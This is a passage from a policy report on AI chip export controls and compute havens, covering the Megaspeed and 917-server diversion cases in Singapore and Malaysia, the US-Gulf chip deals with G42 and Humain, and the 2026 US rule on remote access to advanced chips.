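Prosecution is slow, however. The four accused had not entered pleas by July 2026, 17 months after the first charges, so the allegation that anyone lied is still unproven.

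### A permit to leave but no licence to enter

In July 2025, after allegations of chip smuggling, Malaysia began requiring a permit for American AI chips leaving the country. Teoh identifies two gaps that remained in November 2026, when Malaysia did not require a licence to import AI chips or require data centres to disclose their end users.

The exit permit is much less useful without an import licence, because smugglers do not apply for permits. To find out what they have taken, customs officers need a list of which chips came in and who has them, so that they can visit the owners and count. Import licences would produce that list. Without them, officials must rely on general customs records, which do not separate AI servers well from other computers. This may also be why nobody has fully explained the gap, mentioned earlier, between Chinese and Malaysian figures for the server trade.

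The missing disclosure duty affects rented compute more than smuggling. In a large data centre, one company may own the building, a tenant may install and run the servers, and the tenant's clients may use them from abroad. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report of such an arrangement in Johor. Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, reportedly ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a building owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. If so, an official who asked YTL for a tenant list might have learned about Speedmatrix but not Alibaba.

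For a safety agreement, the disclosure gap is the more serious of the two, because a developer avoiding tests needs to use chips for a few months and has no reason to take them away. Closing the gap would also take fairly little work, since operators already keep billing records.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that rents out computing power on Nvidia chips. American officials began investigating it in 2024, suspecting that it had routed restricted chips to buyers in China. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports.

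Singapore's police and customs had started their own investigation of Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025. According to the fullest account, the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, when American officials inspected the company with its agreement. The police interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, the same day and took her passport.

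The investigators wanted to know whether servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia had then gone somewhere else, contrary to the declarations made in Singapore. They needed records from other countries, especially from Supermicro, an American server supplier, which gave them limited cooperation. Singapore raised this with the American authorities in July 2025 and asked for help several more times from September, but received little.

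In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed any offence over the declarations, but that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering the country. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

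The ministry was defending Singapore's conduct, and its account covers only one side of the exchange. The Justice Department may have withheld evidence to protect its criminal case. Still, the account includes dates and identifies the agencies involved, so the American government could easily contradict it if it were wrong.

Megaspeed maintains that its business was lawful, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). It has hired an American law firm to count all its chips, CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports. If the chips are still in Megaspeed's data centres, the company mainly rented out compute, which the rules of the time largely allowed, but if many are missing, diversion becomes much more likely. The count cannot show who has used the chips, and outsiders will want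 to check it because the company under investigation has paid for it.

The American government took no public action against Megaspeed until November 2026. That month, the press reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, whom American intelligence officials suspect of having worked for Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. About two weeks after the reports, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send American goods to listed companies, and the department will normally refuse one.

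One of the seven is Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). The department said it listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they were involved in diversion or would become involved. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department did not find that any of them had diverted chips.

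### The 917 servers, and where each case stands

On 13 November 2026 Singapore's police charged two more companies in the fraud case, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, and a man who had held senior posts at both. Police allege that the two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). Aperia is accused of obtaining the servers by fraud, and the new defendants are accused of having had reasonable grounds to believe that it did. Because the new charges concern the proceeds of fraud, prosecutors do not have to show that any server reached China.

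| Who | What the authorities have done | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aperia International, three other companies and four people | Singapore charged them with offences including fraud | Charges; the four people had entered no pleas by July |
| Superphi, NJ Global Financial and one officer | Singapore charged them over the 917 servers | Charges |
| Alice Huang | Singapore's police found too little evidence over the declarations, but warned her for giving them inaccurate information | Police finding; she has left Singapore |
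| Megaspeed | The United States and Singapore are investigating; the United States blacklisted it | Suspicion; the listing rests on risk |
| Speedmatrix | Malaysia is checking whether its chips left the country; the United States blacklisted it | Suspicion; the listing rests on risk |

If each of the 917 servers held eight AI chips, as is common, they held about 7,300 in total. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take more than five years on that many H100s, so this case alone does not threaten a limit on frontier training.

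The timing is more worrying, because the alleged purchases went on for nine months and the latest charges came 21 months after the last purchase. A frontier training run can take less than four months, so prosecution at this pace might deter a developer from avoiding a test but would come too late to stop one that did.

### What happened in November 2026

Lenders reacted before the United States had changed its rules. Bankers told Teoh that by 13 November about half of the financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months. YTL's power company, which owns its data-centre business, lost an eighth of its market value that week as investors tried to work out how much it depended on Megaspeed.

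On 16 November the United States announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Cloud providers have 90 days to obtain licences, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries*. Ten days after the announcement, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to the four Southeast Asian countries. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) says it was unclear whether the halt was a temporary measure while Nvidia and its partners worked out how to comply. A complete halt went further than the rule, which requires licences but does not ban sales.

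Opinions differ on how much construction this will prevent. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not pulled out, and that projects relying on Chinese customers might struggle for funding. The former project manager thought that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built.

Malaysia's own figures suggest that a slowdown had already begun. It approved RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting the RM95.8 billion from the first half leaves at most RM28 billion for the third quarter, compared with an average of RM48 billion a quarter in the first half. Approvals of very large projects vary a lot from quarter to quarter, but the drop is a reason not to blame the American rule for all of any later fall.

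The Malaysian government changed its position quickly. On 10 November Johari said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence or formal request from a foreign authority. On 12 November he said Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The next day his ministry said it had not cleared Speedmatrix and was checking with customs whether the company's chips had left the country. By 24 November the ministry had told the national investment agency to instruct data centres not to host or serve any of the seven blacklisted companies.

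Malaysian officials had announced no new evidence of their own in those two weeks. They were responding to the scandal and to the threat of losing the country's chip supply. This supports the earlier argument about chip suppliers' influence, but it also shows that this influence can go unused for years. Investigators had suspected Megaspeed since 2024, and Malaysia acted only when its whole industry was at risk.

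Singapore's position changed less. The journalist Wong Pei Ting (2026) reports in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that the prime minister, when asked about the blacklisting, said Singapore does not enforce American controls but does not want companies to use it to get around them. He said the government is working on a mechanism that would let the United States do its own enforcement. On 17 November the two governments also agreed to discuss practical arrangements for users in Singapore to keep "trusted access" to American technology.

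### Different remedies for renting and diversion

Diversion breaks an existing rule, so the remedy is better enforcement. Malaysia could record chips when they arrive and count them after installation. The countries where the chips are sold, invoiced and delivered would also need to exchange records quickly.

More enforcement would not have stopped most of the renting, because it broke no rule. Malaysia can hardly be blamed for permitting rentals that were legal under American law. The United States first had to decide whether it objected to Chinese companies using advanced chips or only to their possessing them. Until November 2026, its controls mainly prevented possession, and Nvidia's contracts limited how much Chinese business a partner could take.

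Halting shipments is a crude response to either problem. It stops new chips from being diverted, but operators in Johor can still use the chips they already have to serve any customer the law allows. It also hurts buyers who are not under suspicion. Singapore's ministers say the chips in use there mainly serve large companies and the government.

A halt would be a poor way for a safety agreement to deal with renting, because its members would object only to untested frontier training on chips in Belmar, not to the chips themselves. If operators had to report very large training runs and identify the clients behind them, the members could act against those runs without cutting off everyone else. The threat of a halt would still be useful against a state that refused to require such reports.

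### By design, by neglect or for lack of evidence

Malaysia's part is best described as neglect encouraged by profit. The record does not show that it was a haven by design, meaning a state that keeps its rules weak to attract business that other states restrict. The government welcomed data centres, and Chinese customers were a large and mostly lawful part of their business. But it had a strong reason not to look closely at end users. Data centres accounted for more than a third of all the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, and questions might have driven away as many as half of their customers. The industry had also grown from almost nothing in five years, faster than most governments can write laws.

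Singapore opened an investigation after an anonymous tip, without a foreign request, and charged three men within the month, so it was not neglectful in the same way. Its main difficulty was that the evidence was abroad. Money or training would not fix this lack of capacity, since even a rich state with a competent police force cannot compel an American company to open its records.

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, also complained on 13 November that neither the United States nor Singapore had made a formal request about Megaspeed. Singapore's home affairs ministry says it sought information from the United States and "other destination jurisdictions", which presumably include Malaysia. Both statements could be true if Singapore asked informally or about other companies. Either way, three governments with an interest in the same trade had still not combined their records 21 months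 after Singapore's investigation began.

Malaysia and Singapore have good reasons not to police another country's export ban. Both governments can fairly argue that they never agreed to the American controls and have no duty to the United States to enforce them. Checking every server would also slow lawful trade that their economies depend on. Anwar called Malaysia a trading nation, and Singapore's leaders say much the same of their country. These reasons do not explain why Malaysia has never required data centres to disclose who uses the chips on its soil.

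Belmar would have less of an excuse, because it would have consented to the agreement and voted on its rules. But like Singapore, it could be willing to investigate and still be unable to get a supplier's records. The agreement would not solve this problem if it obliged Belmar to report to Arden but did not oblige Arden to make its chip companies answer Belmar's police.

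## The Gulf states: chips in exchange for conditions

The United States tightened its rules after Malaysia's data centres had filled with American chips. In the Gulf, by contrast, it first withheld its best chips from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, then sold them some under conditions. In July 2026 it stopped requiring licences for the Emirati government and a short list of companies. Both Gulf states have money, energy and few AI duties of their own, so they resemble a rich version of Belmar.

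### G42 and its Chinese suppliers

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of the UAE's president. A report by Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee describes G42's close business relationships with Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, and a Chinese genomics institute, and the alarm these caused among American intelligence agencies. The staff were attacking the Trump administration's Gulf policy, so their choice of facts is partisan, but Eastland and King also note G42's historic ties to Huawei in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*. American officials feared that chips sold to G42 would end up in China, or that Chinese customers would use them over a network.

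In late 2023 the United States expanded its export controls and effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from both Gulf countries. ECFR's *Trump’s AI thaw* recounts that major projects stopped or slowed and Chinese companies stepped in with AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. But according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, only the United States can supply advanced chips in the quantities the Gulf wants.

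G42 sided with the United States. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company, and the Biden administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the UAE. In return, G42 had to cut its ties with Chinese technology companies and engineers, according to CEPA, a Washington policy institute. G42 also had to get rid of its Chinese hardware, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

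These terms applied to one company, and the rest of the country kept its Chinese suppliers. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a 2025 Reuters report, found Huawei and Alibaba Cloud still in the UAE. Lawfare notes that an Emirati government services platform relied on Tencent, another Chinese cloud provider. Emirati officials describe this as deliberate policy. In CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, they claim to be "decoupling" from China in AI while trying to keep wider economic ties with both China and the US.

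The Reuters report also quotes an unnamed source who said organised smugglers had moved AI chips to China through the UAE, Malaysia and Singapore. This is much weaker evidence than the court charges and police findings in Singapore.

### The agreements of May 2025

President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 and American partners would build. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, the OpenAI site described earlier. According to an analysis in Just Security, the reported terms were that the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating on the campus.

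Although the deal mostly favoured American companies, G42's fifth of the chips could have made it capable of frontier training by itself. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) calculated that Gulf companies would be on track to build frontier-scale data centres if they acquired more than about 400,000 H100 equivalents in two years. G42 would get 200,000 chips in that time. If they were Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which each do roughly two and a half times the arithmetic of an H100, they would equal about 500,000 H100s.

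American officials promised that the chips would be safe from China. The National (2025) quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on "strong security guarantees to prevent diversion of US technology", and a White House adviser made a similar promise about unauthorised access. Neither explained what the guarantees were. The UAE also committed to matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States.

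The Commerce Department then took months to license any sales. Its first approvals, in October 2025, covered only American companies operating in the UAE, such as Oracle. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that before those approvals, the UAE had agreed to invest an unspecified amount in the United States. The department did not give G42 permission for the 35,000 GB300 chips mentioned earlier until November. By the same rough conversion, those chips would need more than five months to repeat Grok 4's training run.

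The department made that approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Soliman, who favours more exports to the Gulf, wants the department to publish them so that other buyers know what they have to do. The conditions in a safety agreement would also need to be public, because Belmar's neighbours could not tell whether they were getting a worse deal unless they could see what Belmar had accepted in return for its chips.

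### Humain and the Saudi plans

The May 2025 agreements promised Saudi Arabia about a gigawatt of AI computing, starting with an order for 18,000 Nvidia chips, as part of a $600 billion package of deals. In November 2025 Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company, said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hours later the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000, about 6% of the planned purchase, on the same terms as G42's.

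Actual construction is smaller still. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain and Nvidia announced a programme in October 2026 for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, less than a fifth of the power available for computing at DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia. The programme was due to start in the last quarter of 2026, with large-scale deployment from mid-2027. Elon Musk has also announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain.

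The July 2026 change covered only the UAE. For Humain, the United States can still set new terms each time it licenses a sale.

### The end of licences for listed buyers

A licence lets the supplier's government decide how many chips a buyer gets, who may use them and how well the buyer must protect them. On 10 July 2026, the United States gave up that control over some buyers in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists them: Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry; G42 and its subsidiary Core42; and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, along with their subsidiaries. Eastland and King point out that the rule sets no limit on how many chips these buyers can purchase.

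Other companies in the UAE, including state-owned corporations and government contractors, still need licences unless they are added to the list. The commerce secretary decides on requests to join it within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the rule does not specify what an applicant must submit. Anthropic is not among the eight American companies, so it would have to apply too.

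The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to stay on the list. That gives the United States leverage, but the two companies have almost nine months to buy chips and bring them to Abu Dhabi before the deadline.

The official reasons are mostly about the alliance. The rule cites the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran, as well as its status as a Major Defense Partner and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It also praises the UAE's own export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment. (The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

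Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, argue that it is unclear what the United States got in return. They see no new security commitments from the UAE and no concessions on its relations with China or Russia. They add that earlier US licences had limited Chinese customers' remote access to data centres in the UAE, and that those limits disappeared with the licences. They also say the American government now has less information and legal authority to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

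The official documents support much of this criticism. The reaffirmed investment promise dates from May 2025, and help in a war gives no assurance about who uses a data centre. The only new concession could be G42's conversion into an American company. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that Americans will own most of it, which would give Washington more oversight. The United States would then have exchanged control over the chips for control over the company that runs them. That control could last longer because it would not depend on G42 needing another shipment.

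### Who checks the conditions

| Step | Conditions | Who checks | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | G42 drops Chinese hardware, partners and engineers | Commerce Department | The main terms |
| UAE framework, May 2025 | Guarantees against diversion; matching investment in the United States | The two governments | Announcements without the detailed guarantees |
| Licences for American companies in the UAE, October 2025 | Emirati investment in the United States | Commerce Department | Press reports, but not the amount |
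| Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Security and reporting requirements | Commerce Department | That the requirements exist, but not their content |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | Only listed recipients; G42 and Core42 must reapply or become American by April 2027 | Commerce Department | The full rule |

Nearly all the checking falls to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which keeps export control staff in the UAE and works with the local authorities. But according to the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, the bureau laid off staff in 2025 and lost $20 million of its budget, after years of reports that it had too few people. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reports that the bureau's chief still considered enforcement understaffed in July 2026. The bureau estimates that the new rule will reduce licence applications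 by only about 50 a year, so the rule won't free many people for inspections.

In February 2026, G42 announced a framework for verifying who uses chips and tracking them cryptographically, with digital records that are hard to forge. Jacob Helberg of the State Department told Congress that the framework could let American officials see whether anyone was misusing G42's clusters (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

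If the framework works as Helberg described, it would be very useful for a safety agreement. Inspectors would already know who the customers were and would only need to know how much compute each one used to be able to spot a frontier training run. But the framework is voluntary, and G42 announced it when it still needed licences. Since July, G42 has had less reason to maintain the framework, at least until the company has to secure its status in April 2027.

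### The campuses during and after the attacks

Eastland and King report that several data centres in the Gulf were hit during the war. AGSI, an institute that studies the Gulf states, reports that Iran also threatened G42's planned data centre and called American-linked technology companies in the region legitimate targets. Cheap drones can damage a site that costs billions of dollars. For a developer choosing where to train a model, that risk could easily outweigh a few months of safety tests at home.

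In response, the UAE plans to replace its single ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to a Reuters report cited in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026 as the date for the first 200 megawatts. A month later, as noted earlier, Epoch AI listed no working capacity. If the UAE builds all 5 gigawatts, the sites could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

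Splitting the campus would make the UAE less suitable for frontier training, which works best on one site. It would matter less for running finished models, because each site can answer users separately. A developer could still train across the sites by linking them with fast cables or using the distributed training methods described earlier. Inspectors would have more places to visit, and a hardened building may hide the cooling equipment that analysts look for.

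Opinions differ on how much the war will slow building in the Gulf. AGSI expects delay and diversification, but not abandonment. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the case for building there has survived, partly because the Gulf states still have capital to invest. Leber and colleagues were more doubtful in August. They expected companies to be slow to build while the war continued, and noted that G42 has less talent and capacity than the big American cloud companies. Because so little is running yet, the cautious view fits the evidence better for the next year or two, but it is a weak guide to 2030.

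### Which safety duties would follow OpenAI to Abu Dhabi

If OpenAI trained its next frontier model in Abu Dhabi, the conditions on the chips would cover security (who can get at the chips or steal the model), investment in the United States, and whether G42 and Core42 become American companies. They include no safety duties, such as testing the model, reporting a large training run, or holding back a model that fails its tests. The Trump administration left safety out deliberately. The Council on Foreign Relations connects the Gulf deals with Vice President JD Vance's remark that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

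The July rule keeps the restrictions on forbidden uses and users, but a listed company no longer needs the licence in which the Commerce Department could have required tests. The department could still make testing a condition for joining or staying on the list. It judges applicants case by case on national security and foreign policy, including their record of compliance, and a government that wanted to consider safety could add it to that review.

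Few American duties could apply to OpenAI abroad, since Congress has passed no general testing law and nobody can enforce the Paris Declaration, which OpenAI signed. The market rules of the European Union and California would be more likely to still apply after the move, if OpenAI offered the model to users in either place.

OpenAI would therefore gain little by going to Abu Dhabi to avoid safety duties, because it has few at home and most of them would still apply there. This would change if the United States introduced a demanding test that applied only to training on US soil. OpenAI would then be like the Arden developer that already rents suitable compute in Belmar and can easily move a run there.

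A model that the Emirati government trained for its own use would be harder to regulate. Its defence ministry can now buy chips without a licence and would not need to involve an American company, and market rules may not cover a model that is never sold. The UAE signed the Finnish call for control of frontier AI, but that would not require the ministry to report anything.

### A trusted host or a power of its own

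Supporters of the deals see the Gulf as an extension of the American AI industry. Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) argued in *AI Arrives In The Middle East* that the agreements would strengthen America's supply of compute and that America could deal with the security risks. Soliman similarly thinks the United States needs foreign partners to stay ahead of China in total computing power. The chief executive of the chip maker Cerebras welcomed the July change as a way to keep a friendly country on American technology, but he has an interest in saying so because G42 has sought to buy his company's chips.

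On this view, Abu Dhabi could be a good place to host compute under a safety agreement. American companies would run much of the compute, American engineers would know what it was used for, and the host would have a lot to lose by breaking its commitments. This depends on who controls the sites. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* compares four Gulf projects and finds that they differ significantly in American companies' operational control, the clarity of governance and the authority the host country keeps.

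Critics think the UAE is gaining leverage it could later use against its supplier, the United States. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden and first Trump administrations, warned that the country would become one of the world's most important compute hubs and "a backdoor for China". Leber and colleagues are less certain about China, but think the United States has given away control over compute, which may be one of its most valuable assets. They point out that G42 can now buy millions of chips and build data centres at home and abroad.

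Investment gives the Gulf states another kind of leverage. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that regional funds were discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A developer that needed both money and data centres from Abu Dhabi would find it awkward to support a rule that Abu Dhabi disliked. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, has also invested in a Paris data centre with the French developer Mistral. Leber and colleagues interpret this as a wish to keep options outside the American and Chinese AI industries.

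The Iran war may have strengthened that wish. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* describes Gulf governments asking whether their alignment with Washington had made them targets. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) suggests that uncertainty about American policy could give the region's technology companies an edge. This resembles the usual argument for a haven, but it concerns unpredictable policy rather than safety tests.

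The two views could both be right at different times. Today the UAE still depends on American chips, has little of its planned capacity running and has strong reason to host the chips carefully. Once it has a million chips, it could refuse a new condition and keep using them for years. It would eventually need the next generation of American chips, but a disputed three-month training run would be finished long before then.

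### When one supplier can change the terms

The Gulf record supports the idea that chip suppliers can make an exempt state accept duties. G42 gave up Chinese hardware and partners to get American chips. Reporting a large training run would be a much smaller concession for Belmar, so suppliers could probably get Belmar to accept this duty while it was still waiting for its first big shipment.

It also shows how quickly a government can drop a condition that it alone controls. The United States needed help against Iran and wanted investment and export sales, so it relaxed its terms for the UAE. Four months later it announced new licence requirements for Malaysia and Singapore, which could offer less help in that war and had become part of a chip scandal. The United States could make both decisions without another country's agreement.

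The terms could tighten again just as suddenly. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that officials explain the July decision to the Senate, and after Jensen Huang lost the top job at Nvidia, leading members of both parties pressed for new chip controls in the annual defence bill. Leber and colleagues think the UAE's new status may not survive a change of leadership in Washington. This uncertainty gives the UAE a reason to stockpile chips while it can, which is the opposite of what a safety agreement would be meant to encourage.

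A tiered AI agreement could follow the Montreal Protocol and let only a meeting of the members grant exemptions, so that Arden could not waive Belmar's reporting duty in exchange for an airbase. But this rule would require the United States to give up some control over its chip exports, and the July decision shows how much it values that control. The Gulf cases also don't show whether any supplier would refuse to sell chips because a buyer had skipped a safety test, since the United States has so far withheld chips mainly out of fear of China.

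## Rules in force that reach across borders

The United States and the European Union both apply AI rules outside their own territory. The American rules apply to chips wherever they are sent and, since November 2026, also depend on who uses them over a network. The European AI Act applies to AI products supplied to customers in the EU, even if they were developed elsewhere. Neither government wrote its rules with a tiered agreement in mind, but they already affect what a developer could gain by training in Belmar.

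### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to control how much AI compute almost every country could acquire. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips to any buyer in any country. The bureau wanted developers to build the largest training clusters only where the risk of diversion or misuse was fairly low. It noted that Chinese companies had already bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls.

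The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union, could buy almost freely. Macau and the more than 20 states under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, could expect to be refused. The remaining 150 or so countries, including Malaysia, Singapore, India, the Gulf states and the other 17 EU members, faced limits on what they could buy.

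Each country in the middle group had a general allocation equal to about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count towards it. A company from the middle group could get up to about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027 if it met strict security and reporting standards. The administration offered to double a country's allocation if its government aligned its export controls with the American ones.

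Cloud companies from the allied group could apply for a general approval to build in middle-group countries. They could put at most a quarter of their compute outside the allied countries, and at most 7% in any one middle-group country. A company with a million H100 equivalents could therefore have placed 70,000 in Malaysia, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in about seven months. American companies also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States.

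These limits would have made it hard for a country in the middle group to become a haven for frontier training, whatever its own laws. But the conditions concerned theft, diversion and misuse by hostile states. The rule did not require developers to test their models, although its preamble quotes a White House memorandum warning that AI could do harm "even without malicious intent".

Nvidia and Oracle protested that the rule would hand foreign customers to Chinese suppliers. The European Commission objected that it split the EU's single market, since a data centre in Poland would face limits that one in Germany would not. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, partly because it had insulted dozens of friendly countries by treating them as second-tier. The terms reported for the UAE that week would let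 it import ten times as much each year as the rule's general allocation had allowed it over three years.

The rule then stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for 18 months. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies could not be sure which parts of the rule were still valid. In November 2026 the bureau formally removed most of it, including a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. Only that control applied to the trained model itself, which a developer can send from Belmar to Arden as a file.

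### When renting out a chip needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed the Diffusion Rule and introduced the new controls on rented compute. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect when it was published on 19 November 2026, while the public still had 60 days to comment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May that, since November 2023, a company headquartered in China had needed a licence to buy advanced chips, even for a data centre in another country. Renting the chips was still allowed because the bureau had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to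 Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule still controls the movement of chips, but it adds a condition about their use. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or a state under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places. This is narrower than treating remote access as an export, which is how some accounts, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describe the rule. The bureau considers applications case by case, and it exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

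In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to look. The new rule also requires suppliers and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. An operator in Johor that never asked about the clients behind its tenants would therefore have a poor defence.

The rule also covers chips that have already left the supplier. If an operator buys chips for Malaysian banks and later rents them to a large Chinese developer, the operator needs an American licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand. American law counts a change in an item's use or user as a "transfer (in-country)", so the chips do not have to move for the rule to apply. The provision is meant to keep controls from weakening as chips change hands.

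Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A customer could finish most of a 100-day training run in that time. The threat mainly affects future shipments, so it is weakest against an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

The rule's legal basis is not entirely secure. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, American law does not clearly cover compute rented through the cloud, and the bill of that name would settle the matter. Tying the rule to chip transfers avoids some of this difficulty, but Morrison Foerster describes several of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies as contestable.

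### How low the threshold is

The licence requirement applies when a data centre provides more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) to the customers in question. TPP, the measure of chip power in American export rules, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold is about 760 H100s.

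It takes only 200 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, which G42 and Humain have permission to buy, to reach the threshold. That is fewer than three of the 72-chip racks in which Nvidia sells them. Each GB300 does about 15,000 trillion operations a second in 4-bit arithmetic, for a TPP of about 60,000. American rules use whichever precision gives the highest result, but most training needs more than 4 bits. In 16-bit arithmetic, 200 GB300s match only about 500 H100s in performance, so the same legal limit has become about a third stricter for training.

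The table compares the threshold with the limits in the abandoned Diffusion Rule, using the earlier estimate that Grok 4's training run took 14.5 million H100-days.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | Time to repeat Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule: compute for customers from China and similar states | 12 million | 760 | 52 years |
| Diffusion Rule: small buyer, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 23 years |
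| Diffusion Rule: general allocation for a country in the middle group | 790 million | 50,000 | 10 months |
| Diffusion Rule: approved local company in one country, end of 2027 | 5.1 billion | 320,000 | 6 to 7 weeks |

At a site the size of DayOne Nusajaya, Nvidia's private 49% cap would have allowed nearly 380 times as much Chinese business as the new threshold. A limit this low makes sense for a government that wants to keep China behind in AI generally, but in a safety agreement it would create a lot of paperwork for little benefit. A customer needs about 40,000 H100s to finish a run the size of Grok 4's within a year, so even a reporting threshold of 10,000 would leave a wide margin and spare most customers from reporting.

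Operators could get around a threshold by splitting the work between sites, so the rule adds together the compute at "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities on a network that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a unified whole. An operator with three buildings in Johor connected in this way can't treat each one as a separate data centre.

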